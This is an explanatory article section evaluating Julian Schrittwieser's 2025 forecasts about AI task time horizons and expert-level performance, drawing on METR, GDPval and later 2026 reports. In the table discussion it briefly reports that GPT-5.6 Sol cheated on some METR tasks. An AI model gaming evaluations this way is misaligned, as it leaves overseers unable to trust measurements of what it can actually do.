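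## Schrittwieser's later claims about AI coding ability

On 27 September 2025, nearly a year after announcing his move to Anthropic, Schrittwieser published a blog post called *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared the debate about AI to the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many politicians and journalists treated a global outbreak as a remote possibility although the growth in cases already pointed to one. He argued that people see a model make mistakes and conclude that AI will never work at a human level, or notice little difference between two releases and conclude that progress has stopped.

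His evidence came from two organisations other than his employer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found that the length of software task that models could complete was doubling about every seven months. OpenAI had just released GDPval, a test of professional work in 44 occupations. Schrittwieser extended both trends into three forecasts:

- Models will be able to work autonomously for a full day of eight hours by mid-2026.
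- At least one model will match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026.
- Models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

### What a time horizon measures

METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled professional needs to complete it. It pays people to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. Nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each has a result that a computer can check. METR then runs a model six times on every task and fits a curve to its successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can be written as

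P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*, the length at which the curve gives even odds.

GPT-5, METR's top-scoring model when Schrittwieser wrote, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, a figure relayed on LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two points put *k* at about 0.81, so GPT-5 already had roughly a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Whether a model "can" do a day's work therefore depends on how often it has to succeed. Schrittwieser's forecast gives no success rate, but he quoted METR's results at 50%, so that is the fairest standard for judging it.

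His phrase about models working autonomously for full days goes beyond what METR measures. A time horizon describes how hard a task is, and METR warns that it is not how long an agent can act alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person eight hours in an hour or two.

### The eight-hour forecast

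Going from a rounded two hours in August 2025 to eight hours takes two doublings, which at seven months each gives October 2026. GPT-5's exact figure is 1.8 doublings short of eight hours, which gives late August 2026. Schrittwieser's mid-2026 date therefore assumed a somewhat faster pace, with a doubling every five or six months.

The actual pace was faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth means a doubling every 3.6 months, which would put the eight-hour mark in February 2026.

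| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11, 71 or over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The two Claude figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol has three figures because it cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, cheating runs are counted as failures in the lowest figure, left out of the middle one and counted as successes in the highest. METR considered none of the three robust, though even the lowest is above eight hours. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is third-hand.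 In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) takes it from The Information, along with a doubling time that is still 3.6 months.

The forecast probably came true about four months early if the standard is 50% success. METR could not have confirmed it at 80% success by mid-2026. If later models kept GPT-5's ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, a model that could complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time would have a 50% horizon of about 44 hours, and METR regarded any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

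Records of agents at work give less support to the claim that they work "autonomously". Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents between four and eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, according to the company's next report, agents completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without help. Some agents can clearly work alone for hours, but in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's researchers could not rely on them to do so.

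### Matching experts across many industries

GDPval contains 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, across nine sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Typical tasks involve producing a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or declare a tie.

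The headline score is the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the model's work to the human's or call a tie, so it isn't a success rate like METR's. In September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%. Schrittwieser took this as almost matching the experts, which was slightly generous because ties count in the model's favour. That December OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. By the measure he chose, the second forecast came true a year before its deadline.

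It is less clear that GDPval is a good enough measure. Each task comes with instructions and files, and the model gets one attempt, whereas much professional work consists of finding out what a client needs and revising drafts. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) praises the care put into the tasks but calls benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to predict job automation. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) object to the choice of occupations and think a test should cover the fields where advanced models are most valuable, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. The best model scores 12% on their benchmark, but that counts against the forecast only if human experts score higher on the same tasks.

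Epoch AI, a research group, also tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard the group sets for its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but Astra averaged 65% against the employee standard, 17 points below Fable. The same month, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "Professional outputs that match industry standards".

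Hong's result is easier to reconcile with METR's horizons than with GDPval. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor with little knowledge of the project could do in two hours. An employee who already knows the work would be faster and would have a better idea of what matters. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level on one of Epoch AI's tasks, the analysis of a data centre. But Schrittwieser forecast that models would match experts, and the evidence for that in December 2026 is mixed. Models match experts on well-specified assignments in many fields but still fall short in at least some real jobs.

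### How far the trend can be trusted

Epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, and early case counts give little warning of when. METR's data likewise can't rule out a later slowdown in AI progress or show when one would begin. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR didn't try to fit an S-shaped curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because small differences in the early data would give very different ceilings. Schrittwieser's forecasts reach at most 27 months ahead, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk that a slowdown will make them wrong.

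A more practical worry is how few long tasks there are. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models were in the one-to-four-hour range, where METR had only 14 tasks. The topics were public, so a company could train for them, even inadvertently. METR (2026) responded in January by expanding the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raising the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Models soon became too capable for that set too, since only five of its tasks took a person 16 hours or more.

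Human times are also uncertain, because people differ in speed and some fail. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If METR had overstated all its horizons by that factor of 2.3, horizons doubling every 3.6 months would make up the difference in a little over four months. They would then reach eight hours around the beginning of July 2026, the date Schrittwieser gave.

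Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of task length are equal steps in difficulty. He found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model can go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This means that part of the early growth required relatively little improvement. Between two and eight hours, difficulty rises more steadily with the logarithm of human time, so this criticism affects the long history of the trend more than the forecast.

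The record of predictions supports Schrittwieser. In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March she thought this much too conservative, and the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra in November is about 40 hours. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, but that AI experts had underestimated it too. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

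Todd found that company leaders erred in the other direction and were slightly too optimistic. Schrittwieser isn't one of them, but he has an interest in the answer because he works for Anthropic, which sells AI models and went public in November 2026. His use of data from METR and OpenAI reduces this problem because anyone could check the figures. Anthropic's own experience is harder to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) complains that Anthropic has released less detail about its internal use of AI than OpenAI has, and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from an assessment of Anthropic's research.

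### Checkable tasks and open-ended work

The most serious objection is that the trends leave out messier work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do worse without them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that in METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier, more realistic half of the tasks. Those models are now well out of date, but the gap has persisted in newer ones.

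Naam tries to measure it by comparing estimates based on METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's records of their own staff's AI use. At 80% success, he puts the estimates for the same models at 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, he reconstructs a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

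These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which is a conversion from Epoch AI's index. The 80% standard is also hard to meet on real requests, because some may be impossible. If more than a fifth of them are, no model can reach 80% overall. Naam discusses both points in replies to his critics. A large difference would remain even if he were wrong by a factor of five.

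METR has since tested models directly on open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which Newsroom America summarises in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training helps to explain the difference between performance on these tasks and performance in coding. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics. A choice of research direction can't be checked this way, and it may take months to find out whether it was right.

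Performance on open-ended tasks is improving too. METR now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar". Nobody has enough measurements yet to say how fast performance is improving. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Like Schrittwieser, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think that changes in people and organisations will determine how soon the effects are felt. They therefore dispute his further claim that 2026 would be a pivotal year for AI's spread through the economy. Sales are one sign in his favour, since customers evidently find the models useful whether or not they match experts. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue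 had reached a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, whereas superforecasters had expected $90 billion by December.

### The connection to AlphaCode

Schrittwieser doesn't mention AlphaCode in the essay, so any link between the two is an inference. AlphaCode can be read as an early example of the pattern he describes. It could solve only easy problems and needed an enormous number of attempts, but within four years its successors were beating the best human contestants. Its failures in 2022 were therefore a poor guide to what the field would achieve by 2026.

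AlphaCode is weak evidence for his forecasts, though. Codeforces contestants have only about 18 to 36 minutes for each problem, and an automated judge checks every answer. AlphaCode's results therefore come from the kind of work where progress has been fastest, and they can't show whether that progress carries over to long or open-ended projects. METR wouldn't count a whole contest as a long task either, because its problems are separate and several people could solve them in parallel.

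AlphaCode also gives reason to be cautious about extrapolating trends. Its sampling results and Davis's extrapolation to longer programs both suggested that progress would stall, because they assumed a fixed model. Schrittwieser's trend spans successive models, so it includes improvements in method that nobody had foreseen, but it also depends on researchers continuing to find such improvements.

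The AlphaCode paper, which Schrittwieser co-authored, comes closest to a forecast in its discussion of broader impact. Li and colleagues wrote that the work had few direct applications outside competitive programming. They expected that better code generation could eventually make programmers more productive and help untrained people write software. They also thought it might increase the supply of programmers and reduce demand for them. However, they noted that writing code is only part of the job, and that earlier tools such as compilers had moved programmers to more abstract work.

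They warned that, in the longer term, coding ability could lead to systems that write and improve themselves, and so to rapid advances in AI. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* examined how much coding agents were speeding up the company's research and what this indicated about self-improvement. According to Newsroom America, METR's redacted assessment suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. OpenAI wrote in a post quoted by Fortune that its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.
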